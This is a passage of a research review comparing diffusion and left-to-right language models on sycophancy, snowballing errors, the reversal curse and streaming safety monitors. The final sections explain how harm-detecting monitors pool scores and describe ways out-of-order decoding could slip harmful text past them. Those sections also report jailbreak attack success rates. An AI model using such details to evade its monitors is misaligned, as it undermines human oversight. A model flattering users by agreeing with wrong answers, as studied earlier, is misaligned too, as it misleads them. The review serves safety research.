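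The model might also settle on its answer early and reveal it only gradually. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites earlier work that used probes to find models that fix their answer early and then keep writing reasoning. However, Duszenko and colleagues note that a wrong suggestion without the preceding conversation usually did not change their models' answers, so results from models that answer with one letter may not carry over to reasoning models.

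*Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to distinguish a hint that affects one part of the reasoning from one whose bias builds up mostly without being mentioned. Resampling shows where the answer shifts, but it doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the computation, because each new token adds to both.

Researchers could use an ordinary reasoning model to separate the effect of an anchor's text from the effect of the computation that normally precedes it. Pasting an anchor at the start of the reasoning would supply the text without that computation. Replacing the reasoning so far with neutral text of the same length would keep most of the computation but remove the commitment. Neither experiment could distinguish the effect of where the anchor appears from the effect of when it is written, which requires a model that writes in other orders.

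### No measurement in diffusion models

No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in a diffusion language model. The benchmark by Mo and colleagues covers safety, privacy and fairness but not sycophancy. The verdict on when sycophancy begins within an answer is therefore "untested".

Studies of accuracy suggest that the timing could be quite different in diffusion models. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that, halfway through generation, LLaDA's top predictions already gave the correct answer to 24.2% of school mathematics problems. Answer tokens also changed less often than reasoning tokens and settled earlier.

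The answer format also matters. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that diffusion models stay accurate whether the prompt asks for the answer or the reasoning first, because the sampler postpones low-confidence tokens, such as the final answer. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), however, two LLaDA models and Dream filled a reserved one-token answer slot very early. Delaying that slot improved accuracy more than delaying a reasoning token did.

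A user's suggestion might make early commitment worse. Yao and colleagues found that just mentioning an option raised its probability, and that this accounted for at least half of the increase from a professor's endorsement. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions could therefore commit to the user's answer before the model has written any reasoning. If so, diffusion models with a reserved answer slot would be more sycophantic than left-to-right models that reason first.

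### An experiment that would decide it

LLaDA is the best model to start with because it inherits no weights from a left-to-right model. Researchers would first check that LLaDA is sycophantic at all by measuring how much a suggestion shifts its prediction for a single blank answer slot. They would then use the conversations from *Sycophantic Anchors*, keeping only questions that LLaDA answers correctly without pressure.

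Each answer would have 128 tokens of reasoning, divided into eight blocks of 16, and a one-token answer slot that stays blank until the end. The sampler would fill the blocks from left to right in one run and from the middle outward in the other, in the order 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8. In both runs, it would fill each block one token at a time from left to right. Writing the whole answer from right to left would be less useful, because reasoning usually ends with its conclusion, so the first block written would trivially settle the answer.

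The researchers would have the model complete the answer 20 times before the first block and 20 times after each block, and record how often the answer is correct. For 100 conversations, this takes 18,000 completions per order, compared with more than 200,000 in the original study. LLaDA predicts the blank answer slot at every step, so they could also watch its prediction shift toward the user's answer.

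A further run would replace the committed reasoning with neutral text that restates the question. Testing the effect of extra computation without committing any tokens requires DiffusionGemma. LLaDA carries only its tokens from one step to the next, so repeating a pass on the same text gives the same predictions. DiffusionGemma also feeds its previous predictions into the next step, so it could run extra steps while the sampler accepts no tokens.

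| Explanation | Largest effect when the middle comes first | Neutral text replaces the reasoning | Extra steps with nothing accepted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt settles the answer | No block; the preference is there from the start | Little change | Little change | Order-independent |
| The first text written commits the model | Block 4, written first | Less sycophancy | Little change | Order-bound |
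| The opening has special influence | Block 1, written seventh | Less sycophancy if it replaces the opening | Little change | Position-bound |
| Weighing the claim takes computation | No single block; a steady rise | Little change | More sycophancy | Order-independent |

The unusual order could make LLaDA's reasoning worse, and the model might then follow the user's suggestion only for lack of a better answer. Each run therefore needs a control conversation without the suggestion, so that the researchers can use a difference in differences to compare the suggestion's effect across orders.

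Researchers could also let the model revise tokens it has already committed. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Lin Yao, 2026) describes a sampler that blanks out committed tokens when the model now gives them a low probability, then refills them. This sampler should reduce sycophancy if the cause is early text that the model cannot change. But if the user's suggestion keeps the wrong answer's probability high, the sampler would leave those tokens in place and the sycophancy would remain.

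## Errors that build on earlier errors, and facts learned in one direction

An early mistake can shape the rest of an answer, as can an early sentence that sides with the user. In snowballing, a model states something false and then makes further false claims to support it. Researchers have blamed this on left-to-right generation since they first measured it in 2023. They also blame left-to-right training for the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot recall A when asked about B. Experiments on diffusion models can test both explanations.

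### The original snowballing experiment

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began 95.7% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.4% that way. GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.9%.

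When the models were wrong, they always went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and wrote that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked about each false claim in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as wrong, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own. The models therefore had the knowledge to avoid most of these claims.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. First, testing whether a number is prime takes more sequential steps than a transformer can carry out in one pass, so the first word of the answer is partly a guess. Second, that word stays in the text, and a coherent explanation has to agree with it. Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims, because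 a mistake in the reasoning could start the same process.

The low accuracy is weak evidence about ability, because every question within a set had the same correct answer. A model that habitually called large numbers composite would fail the prime questions. The researchers also never replaced the first word of an answer and let the model continue, so they did not test directly whether that word caused the false claims.

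Newer left-to-right models show a similar pattern in long factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the individual claims in answers from Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, which is true only in relative terms. After a supported claim, the error rate was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The two ratios imply error rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was also more reliable after a mistake.

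Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti partly addressed this by adjusting a model's next-token probabilities where it disagreed sharply with a stronger model, so that the disagreement varied less between candidate tokens. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. The method kept the average disagreement fixed, but it used the stronger model's probabilities, which may have supplied some knowledge.

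### Factual errors in matched pairs

In Guo and Tan's matched pairs of base models, the models that process their whole answer at once made more factual errors than the autoregressive ones. The reverse might be expected if many factual errors came from early mistakes that can't be corrected. Guo and Tan asked 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, requested 250 long answers and asked about 2,000 invented animals, plants and medicines. All figures are percentages, and the second column excludes questions the model declined to answer.

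| Model | Wrong answers to short questions | Short questions answered correctly, of all asked | Supported claims in long answers | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, autoregressive | 85.9 | 10.3 | 40.8 | 73.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 95.1 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | 89.1 | 9.1 | 37.6 | 94.1 |
| Dream-7B, diffusion | 92.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 98.5 |

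The gap on short questions is 9 points between LLaDA and Llama-3 but 3.5 points between Dream and Qwen2.5, which share most of their knowledge. Differences in training data therefore probably explain part of the larger gap.

The sampler may explain another part. Guo and Tan had LLaDA denoise each answer as a single block, committing the token it was most confident about at each step, wherever it fell in the block. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* found that this rule is less accurate in mathematics than always filling the leftmost blank. Switching to the leftmost blank raised the tuned LLaDA's accuracy from 50% to 72% with one prompt and from 36% to 82% with another. Committing the most confident token first could also increase factual errors, but nobody has repeated the factual tests with the leftmost-first order.

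Instruction-tuned models give mixed results. Tuned Dream treated 48% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for tuned Qwen2.5, but Dream often avoided the error only by refusing to discuss medicines. LLaDA2.0-mini, a larger diffusion model converted from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, accepted 39%, compared with 80% for its parent. Two stock phrases account for 861 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals, so it may have learned a habit of expressing doubt about names rather than a better ability to tell which ones it has information about. On the short questions, its error rate was 89.9% and its parent's was 90.6%. A diffusion model therefore does not have to make more factual errors than an autoregressive one.

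### More steps, and errors peculiar to diffusion

Guo and Tan also varied the number of denoising steps for 1,024-token answers, from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's score for accuracy and coverage stayed at about 0.27, while Dream's improved with every increase. They attribute this to Dream's freer writing order, which they say allows continuous refinement.

That explanation is doubtful because Dream cannot change a token it has committed. Extra steps can only improve its predictions for the remaining blanks. With 128 steps, it commits an average of eight tokens at a time without coordinating them, so some of the gain may come from committing fewer at once. Dream also often commits tokens in an order close to left to right.

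Human annotators looked for three kinds of breakdown in 200 faulty answers from the diffusion models. Some answers showed more than one:

| Breakdown | What happens | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The answer stops abruptly, sometimes in mid-phrase | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | Repeated fragments or placeholders remain | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | The answer turns to an unrelated subject | 38% | 58% |

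In one case of context intrusion, a model gave a common name for the mushroom *Suillus salmonicolor* and then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan suggest that the model sometimes commits to a number or programming keyword far ahead in the text and then has to write something that leads up to it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the stray token. They also did not annotate the autoregressive models' answers, and base models of any kind often drift to a new subject after answering a question. Context intrusion may therefore be less specific to diffusion than they claim.

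### Whether early mistakes spread in a diffusion model

Guo and Tan conclude that snowballing is "not eliminated but transformed", because mistakes in early denoising steps become permanent and corrupt the rest of the answer. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) also points out that LLaDA and Dream keep their early mistakes. But the error rates in the matched pairs don't show whether one error caused another. A model that knows less would have a higher error rate even without snowballing.

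Better evidence comes from *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, which traced every committed token in four diffusion models. The standard sampler commits a token to each blank whose top prediction has a probability of at least 0.9. If no blank meets that threshold, a fallback rule commits the single most confident prediction, even if its probability is low. Fallback commits made up 11% to 35% of all commits, but 61% to 72% of the failures that left-to-right decoding avoided began with a fallback commit made while blanks remained to its left.

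The researchers then replayed failed answers, changing only the first step that departed from a left-to-right answer to the same problem and letting the model continue. This repaired the answer more often than changing a similar earlier step did. A single early commitment can therefore cause a later failure in a diffusion model.

Committing an end-of-text token too early is especially harmful, because the rest of the answer then has to fit in front of it. In a 3-billion-parameter Nemotron diffusion model with 128-token blocks, only 48% of answers were correct when the fallback rule had committed this token too early. When the sampler could place the token only at the leftmost blank, the model solved 85% to 89% of the same problems.

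A diffusion model can also commit to a conclusion before working it out, as GPT-4 did with its opening "No", even when the conclusion comes last in the text. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that confident predictions near the end of an answer can become final before the calculations behind them are done. Its researchers took 2,000 worked arithmetic problems and hid some digits of the working and all digits of the final answer. When the hidden working was more uncertain, the model got the final answer wrong 17 to 30 percentage points more often.

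### Models that can take tokens back

Zhang and colleagues proposed backtracking as a remedy, and token editing is another. After each round of filling blanks, LLaDA2.1 rescores every visible token in the answer. It replaces a token if the model's top prediction for that position is now a different token and its probability is above a set threshold.

LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by correcting random tokens, such as "banana" in place of "capital". Its own mistakes are harder to spot because they fit the surrounding text. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) briefly trained LLaDA2.1-mini further to correct its own wrong guesses. Accuracy on Chinese school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, mostly because the model more often wrote down the right final number after correct reasoning. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose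 only from 43.7% to 44.6%, but the number of edits per answer halved, so some of the original edits had apparently done harm.

Editing changes few tokens in practice. On 164 programming problems, *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) compared each token a model first accepted with the one in the finished block. They differed for 0.27% of tokens in DiffusionGemma and 2.8% in LLaDA2.1-mini. *Sumi* (2026) tested a diffusion model that can overwrite any token, using up to eight times the usual number of passes. At least 58% of the extra passes overwrote something, but the model usually changed the token back. At most 1% of the final tokens differed, and accuracy did not improve.

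These results suggest that a model must be able to recognise a mistake as well as change it. A model can assign a high probability to a false claim because the tokens around it were written to agree with it. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) argues for blanking suspicious tokens instead of replacing them, so that they stop influencing the other predictions. Replacement also keeps the number of tokens fixed, which makes it hard to correct a short name to a long one. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds insertion and deletion, and reports much stronger self-correction when the first draft contains many errors.

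Even DiffusionGemma can revise only its current block. Its answers to the hard benchmark questions in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* average about 16 blocks, so a mistake in the first block can influence about 15 later ones. Within a block, it can replace a wrong early guess, as it did in the arithmetic example, and so avoid the failure that Zhang and colleagues described.

Snowballing is probably order-bound. Early commitments lead to later errors in diffusion models that cannot revise them, even when the early token is near the end of the text. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment on a diffusion model. Researchers could put the wrong answer word before the explanation in one run, put it after the explanation in another, and leave it blank in a third. They could then count the false claims in each explanation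 that the model rejects in a separate conversation. If a wrong word in either place produces more of these claims than a blank does, the effect is order-bound. Repeating the test on LLaDA2.1 with editing switched on and off would show how much revision helps.

### Why a fact learned forwards may not work backwards

The reversal curse affects facts that a model learned during training. A model trained on the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may complete that sentence correctly but be unable to name the director when given the film. Strong models can usually reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem is in recalling the fact rather than in the logic.

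*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains the reversal curse with a one-layer network. The network stores its knowledge in a table Y, where Y(A, B) measures how strongly seeing B supports predicting A. When a left-to-right model trains on "A is B", it predicts B after seeing A, which strengthens Y(B, A). It has not yet seen B when it predicts A, so Y(A, B) does not change.

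In a two-token version with all entries initially zero, training moves the probability of B after A toward 1 but leaves the probability of A after B at 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, that is 0.002%.

A masked diffusion model also trains on examples in which A is blank and B is visible, which strengthens Y(A, B) too. Many researchers offer only this explanation, but Jeon and colleagues point out that it is incomplete. The model learns to fill the blank in "□ is B", where B is on the right, whereas a reversed question has the form "B is □", where B is on the left. A complete explanation must also show how the knowledge transfers from one arrangement to the other.

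In their model, B adds the following amount to the score for A at the blank:

contribution = α · Y(A, B),

where α is the share of attention that the blank gives to B. Changing the word order changes α but not Y(A, B). Suppose Y(A, B) is 6 and α is 0.8 in the trained order and 0.5 in the reversed one. The contributions are then 4.8 and 3.0, so the reversed question still benefits from what the model learned.

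This works only if the information that B passes on does not depend on B's position. Modern networks mostly meet this condition because they use position only to decide how much attention one token gives another. Older networks add the position to the token's representation. Jeon and colleagues tested both designs on ten-character strings, each made up of one lowercase letter, its capital and zeros. In training, the lowercase letter always came first. In tests where the capital came first, the diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter 11.5% of the time with the older design, 43.1% with RoPE, the method that LLaDA uses, and 99.8% with ALiBi, another modern method. A one-layer autoregressive model never recovered it.

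### Reverse recall in LLaDA and Dream

Nie and colleagues had already reported that LLaDA has an advantage in reverse recall. Jeon and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning five chat models on facts stated in only one direction. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions each model then answered correctly. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
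|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream-7B, diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, autoregressive | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, autoregressive | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The autoregressive models did learn the facts in the trained direction. In that direction, both Qwen models scored higher than Dream on the family facts, and all three autoregressive models scored higher than Dream on T-REx. The comparison between Dream and Qwen2.5 is the most informative because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. Diffusion training was enough to change how the model learned new facts.

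Diffusion models still have this problem to some degree. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. The model named A's parent correctly 92.0% of the time. When the question was reversed, its accuracy fell to 46.7% for "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% for "Whose parent is B?" He, Wei and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence of the reversal curse.

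Much of that drop may have nothing to do with direction. When the researchers asked "Whose child is A?", which still goes from A to B, accuracy was only 24.5%. A new phrasing in the trained direction therefore lowered accuracy as much as the worse of the two reverse questions did. LLaDA seems to have learned the form of the question as well as the fact. The researchers also trace 27% of the errors to names that LLaDA broke up because it predicts their parts separately.

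### Training targets, attention and data

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether a model needs to attend in both directions to recall facts in reverse. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, which keeps its causal mask, on texts that first give a fact with some words hidden and then repeat it in full, so for a fact of the form "A is B", the model sometimes has to predict A after seeing B. Its reverse accuracy was 45% on invented celebrities and 17% on nonsense words, versus almost zero after ordinary next-token training. BERT, which attends in both directions, scored 86% and 60%, but it differs from Gemma in many other ways.

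Reverse accuracy depended on whether the model ever had to predict A from B. When the researchers never hid A, it fell to 0% in both kinds of model. Attention in both directions is thus neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for recalling facts in reverse. The experiment was easier than that of Jeon and colleagues in one respect, because most facts in the training data appeared in both directions and only the test facts appeared in one.

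Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the models represent a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. This is compatible with the shared storage in the one-layer theory, where Y(B, A) and Y(A, B) are also separate entries. Diffusion training fills in both, and the model uses Y(A, B) whenever it has to get from B to A, regardless of word order.

Left-to-right models can also improve without hidden words. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding regularising examples to the training data is enough, even for a one-layer transformer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. They overcame it with a design based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture, without special data or attention to later text. So although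 next-token prediction makes the failure likely, left-to-right models can avoid it.

The near-total form of the reversal curse is an artifact of ordinary left-to-right training on facts stated in one direction. The closest verdict is "order-bound", though this refers to the order in which the model predicts tokens during training rather than the order in which it later writes. The theory implies that a model trained from right to left would recall A from B but not B from A. It also implies that LLaDA should keep most of its reverse recall even when its sampler writes strictly from left to right, because the knowledge is already in its weights.

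## Monitors that read an answer as it is generated

In addition to refusals, developers use monitors that check an answer as the model writes it and stop generation if the answer turns harmful. Most of these monitors are built for left-to-right models, which add words only to the end of an answer. Diffusion models can produce words in any order, and some can change words they have already written. A monitor built for left-to-right text may therefore stop a harmless answer or miss a harmful one.

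### How a streaming monitor works

A streaming monitor scores each new token for how harmful the exchange looks so far. It can be a separate language model that reads the text, or a probe that reads activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Before any pooling, its score for token t is

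zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ holds the activations at that token from every layer, and training sets w and b. A positive score means that the probe rates harm as more likely than not.

A single odd token can score high by accident, so the monitor pools the scores before acting on them. A common method is the exponential moving average, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write as

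mₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁,

with m₀ = 0 and α = 0.5. Suppose the monitor stops an answer when m reaches 2.5, and four tokens score −2, −2, 4 and 4. The average runs −1, −1.5, 1.25, 2.625, so the monitor stops the answer at the fourth token. If the fourth token had scored −2, the average would have dropped to −0.375 and the answer would have continued.

Training such a monitor is difficult because the labels usually describe whole exchanges, and harmful answers often begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average each token's score over 16 tokens and weight its training loss in proportion to the exponential of that average. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless even if harm comes later, but training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

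In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead label every token. They cut off an unsafe answer after each token and have several language models complete each truncated version. They label a token unsafe, along with all later ones, if it is the first after which at least 85% of the completions are unsafe and a judge model also classifies the text so far as unsafe.

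### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

In Anthropic's system, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.05%, since some of the flagged queries may have been harmful.

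The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. In roughly 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a separate model that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It raises an alarm only when it labels two tokens in a row controversial or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On seven sets of English answers, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 81.8 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for a version that reads finished answers. Seeing only the text so far therefore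 lowers the score by about two points. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the monitor's first alarm fell in that sentence about 86% of the time.

Google's probes for Gemini check the user's request, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes that check answers to future work. The probe they selected detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short harmful ones. Its overall error, weighted mainly toward false alarms, was 2.64%. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request lowered the error to 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sending Flash only the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide.

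### Where the design depends on left-to-right writing

A streaming monitor must rescore any token that changes after it is scored. LLaDA does not change a token after committing it, but DiffusionGemma can still revise any position in its current block.

In one example from Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. Its top prediction was 9 at the fourth denoising step but changed to the correct answer, 8, within three more steps. A monitor that scored this position only at the fourth step would have judged a 9 that the user never saw. It would also miss a harmful word that replaced a harmless one after that step.

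Draft words can also affect the answer and then disappear. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor that reads only the finished text cannot detect this step.

The design also requires each score to depend only on earlier text. Suppose a model writes the safety warning "Never mix bleach with ammonia", with one token per word. A left-to-right monitor reads "Never" first and can give every later word a low score. A diffusion model might fill in the same sentence as follows, with invented scores from 0 to 1:

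| Step | Text so far | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ bleach □ ammonia | 0.30 |
| 2 | □ mix bleach with ammonia | 0.85 |
| 3 | Never mix bleach with ammonia | 0.02 |

If the monitor stops answers at 0.80, it blocks a safety warning one step before the word that makes it safe.

Measurements on LLaDA show that scores do change this way. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* scored tokens by how closely their activations matched a harm-associated direction much like the refusal direction. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens that scored as risky when LLaDA committed them still did 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. LLaDA cannot change a committed token, so the scores of the rest must have fallen because the surrounding text had changed.

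Pooling can fail too. If a diffusion model commits the two harmful tokens from the earlier example first and last, the scores arrive as 4, −2, −2, 4, and the moving average runs 2, 0, −1, 1.5. The average never reaches the limit of 2.5, although the finished text is the same. Averaging over neighbouring positions instead of successive commitments would fix this, but some of the neighbours may still be blank.

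Finally, a streaming monitor needs a sensible place to stop. If it stops a left-to-right answer at token 40, the user has at most a readable opening. Halfway through generation, LLaDA may have written parts of the beginning, middle and end, with gaps between them. DiffusionGemma finishes its blocks from left to right, so a monitor can stop cleanly every 256 tokens, but the finished block may already contain a complete set of short harmful instructions.

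Repeated scoring also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Under the usual rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes, an answer counts as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. A 128-token answer generated left to right gets 128 scores. If a diffusion model generates an answer of the same length in 128 steps, and the monitor scores every position at each step, the answer gets 16,384 scores. If each score had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the false-alarm rate per answer would rise from 0.13% to 15%. Scores for the same position at successive steps are similar, so the real increase would be much smaller, but developers would still have to set the threshold again.

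### Training the model to signal harm

Alternatively, the diffusion model itself can be trained to signal harm wherever it arises. In *A2D*, Jeung and colleagues mask a random share of a harmful answer's tokens, as in ordinary diffusion training, and train the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. For safe answers, including refusals, the model learns to restore the original tokens as usual.

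They applied this training to LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, which had already had safety training. Across five kinds of test, LLaDA's average harmful-answer rate fell from 60.2% to 6.8%, and Dream's fell from 40.2% to 2.8%. General ability barely changed. The table shows the rate for LLaDA under PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request, in five decoding orders:

| Decoding order | Before A2D | After A2D |
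|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 | 22.5 |
| Random | 73.1 | 18.1 |
| Highest probability first | 76.3 | 12.5 |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| Right to left | 76.9 | 8.8 |

The training helped in every order, though least in left-to-right generation. Jeung and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' KL divergence test on LLaDA, comparing the tuned and base models at each denoising step as a harmful answer filled in. Before the new training, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon faded, whether the order was left to right, most confident first or random. After the new training, it stayed high throughout. In random order, the earliest steps can fill in words anywhere in the answer, so the high divergence before the new training follows the order of generation. This is good evidence for shallow-step alignment, but Jeung and colleagues reported the divergence by step,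 not position, so the opening words could still have some extra effect.

The probability of an end-of-text token can also be used to monitor an answer as it is generated. In examples from *A2D*, it rises sharply when an answer that began harmlessly turns harmful. The software can also check this probability in the first denoising step and refuse a plainly harmful request before the model commits any text. With a threshold of 0.9, this early check made refusals six times faster and wrongly rejected 1.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With a threshold of 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, but wrong rejections increased. Both speedups apply to refusals made before any text exists, so they don't show how quickly the method stops an answer that becomes harmful midway.

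The early check uses only the leftmost blank because a monitor that read later positions could mistake the end-of-text tokens after a short answer for a sign of harm. If the right answer is just "okay", every later position should be end-of-text. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma predicts the length of its answer almost at once. For a question about photosynthesis, it was nearly certain after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, and the answer ended at 50 tokens.

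The direction of generation can cause the same confusion. When Dream generates text from right to left, it produces mostly end-of-text tokens even without A2D training. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to Dream's origin in Qwen2.5.

A2D also makes the monitor part of the model it is supposed to check, so a request that defeats the model's safety training may go undetected. Anthropic's system benefits from having two separate parts, a probe and an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of these two were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with the external classifier improved detection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for external monitors in *D²-Monitor*, because models trained with alignment methods such as A2D remain vulnerable to attack.

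### Reading the blanks before any text exists

A diffusion model computes activations for every blank in its answer before it commits any tokens. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested whether these activations can predict a harmful answer. They trained one linear classifier on LLaDA's activations for the prompt and another on its activations for the blank answer, and combined the two scores.

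Without a detector, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 63.3% of the attacks on average. The prompt classifier reduced this to 11.3%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 3.3%, while refusals on ordinary benchmarks stayed below 1%. Neither classifier was always better, and each caught attacks that the other missed.

Adding a classifier on the blank answer therefore improves on the prompt classifier alone, but the reason is less clear. A second classifier can help just because it makes different mistakes, even if both use the same information about the request. A left-to-right model also has informative activations before it writes, and Howard and colleagues used those at the last token of the prompt to predict refusals. A useful control would be to append placeholder tokens to a left-to-right model's prompt and train a second classifier on their activations. If that produced a similar gain,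 the advantage would not be specific to diffusion.

This method should be less sensitive to decoding order than a streaming monitor, because it runs before the sampler chooses any position to fill. But it works from the model's initial state, so it may miss harm that depends on which tokens the sampler draws later.

### Following the denoising steps

Monitors can also use the intermediate steps of generation. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained probes to read activations at seven points in a 128-step run and predict whether LLaDA and Dream would answer correctly. Accuracy is given as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

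| Task | AUC at the first reading | AUC late in denoising |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Programming | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

On the three non-JSON tasks, denoising added about 0.08 to 0.11. The first reading was mostly no better than a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. Chiu and Liu conclude that the early signal mainly reflects how difficult the prompt is.

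They also describe the later gain as unique to diffusion models, but their experiment does not establish this. They probed Qwen2.5 only before it began to write, although a left-to-right model also produces new activations with every token. A fair comparison would probe both kinds of model after the same share of the answer. Answer length may explain part of the gain, since matching answers by length lowered the AUC by up to 0.09. The experiment also tested probes for correctness, not harm.

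Liu and colleagues studied probes that detect harm in four diffusion models, averaging the activations over all token positions at each step. On most of the models, probes that used every step did better than probes that used only the last. They also counted "hesitation steps", at which the probe's score was close to the line between safe and unsafe. The simple probe was less reliable on answers with more of these steps, and its F1 was about 30 points lower on answers with the most than on answers with the fewest. Their monitor therefore sends answers with many hesitation steps to a larger probe.

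The labels in this study describe the prompts, not the answers, so the probes may be recognising a harmful request more reliably from several readings without detecting harm that emerges in the answer. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* gives some evidence that harm does emerge there. In LLaDA's first block, the paper's harm scores were weak early in denoising, stronger in the middle and highest late, so a monitor that read only the first few steps would have had a weaker signal.

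Research on detecting false answers makes more use of the whole decoding trace, the record of a model's intermediate steps. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that learns which steps are most informative. Detectors for left-to-right models read a single generation step, which *TraceDet* argues suits diffusion models poorly because signs of a false answer often emerge over many steps. *DynHD* (2026) instead learns how a model's uncertainty normally develops for a given question and looks for departures from that pattern.

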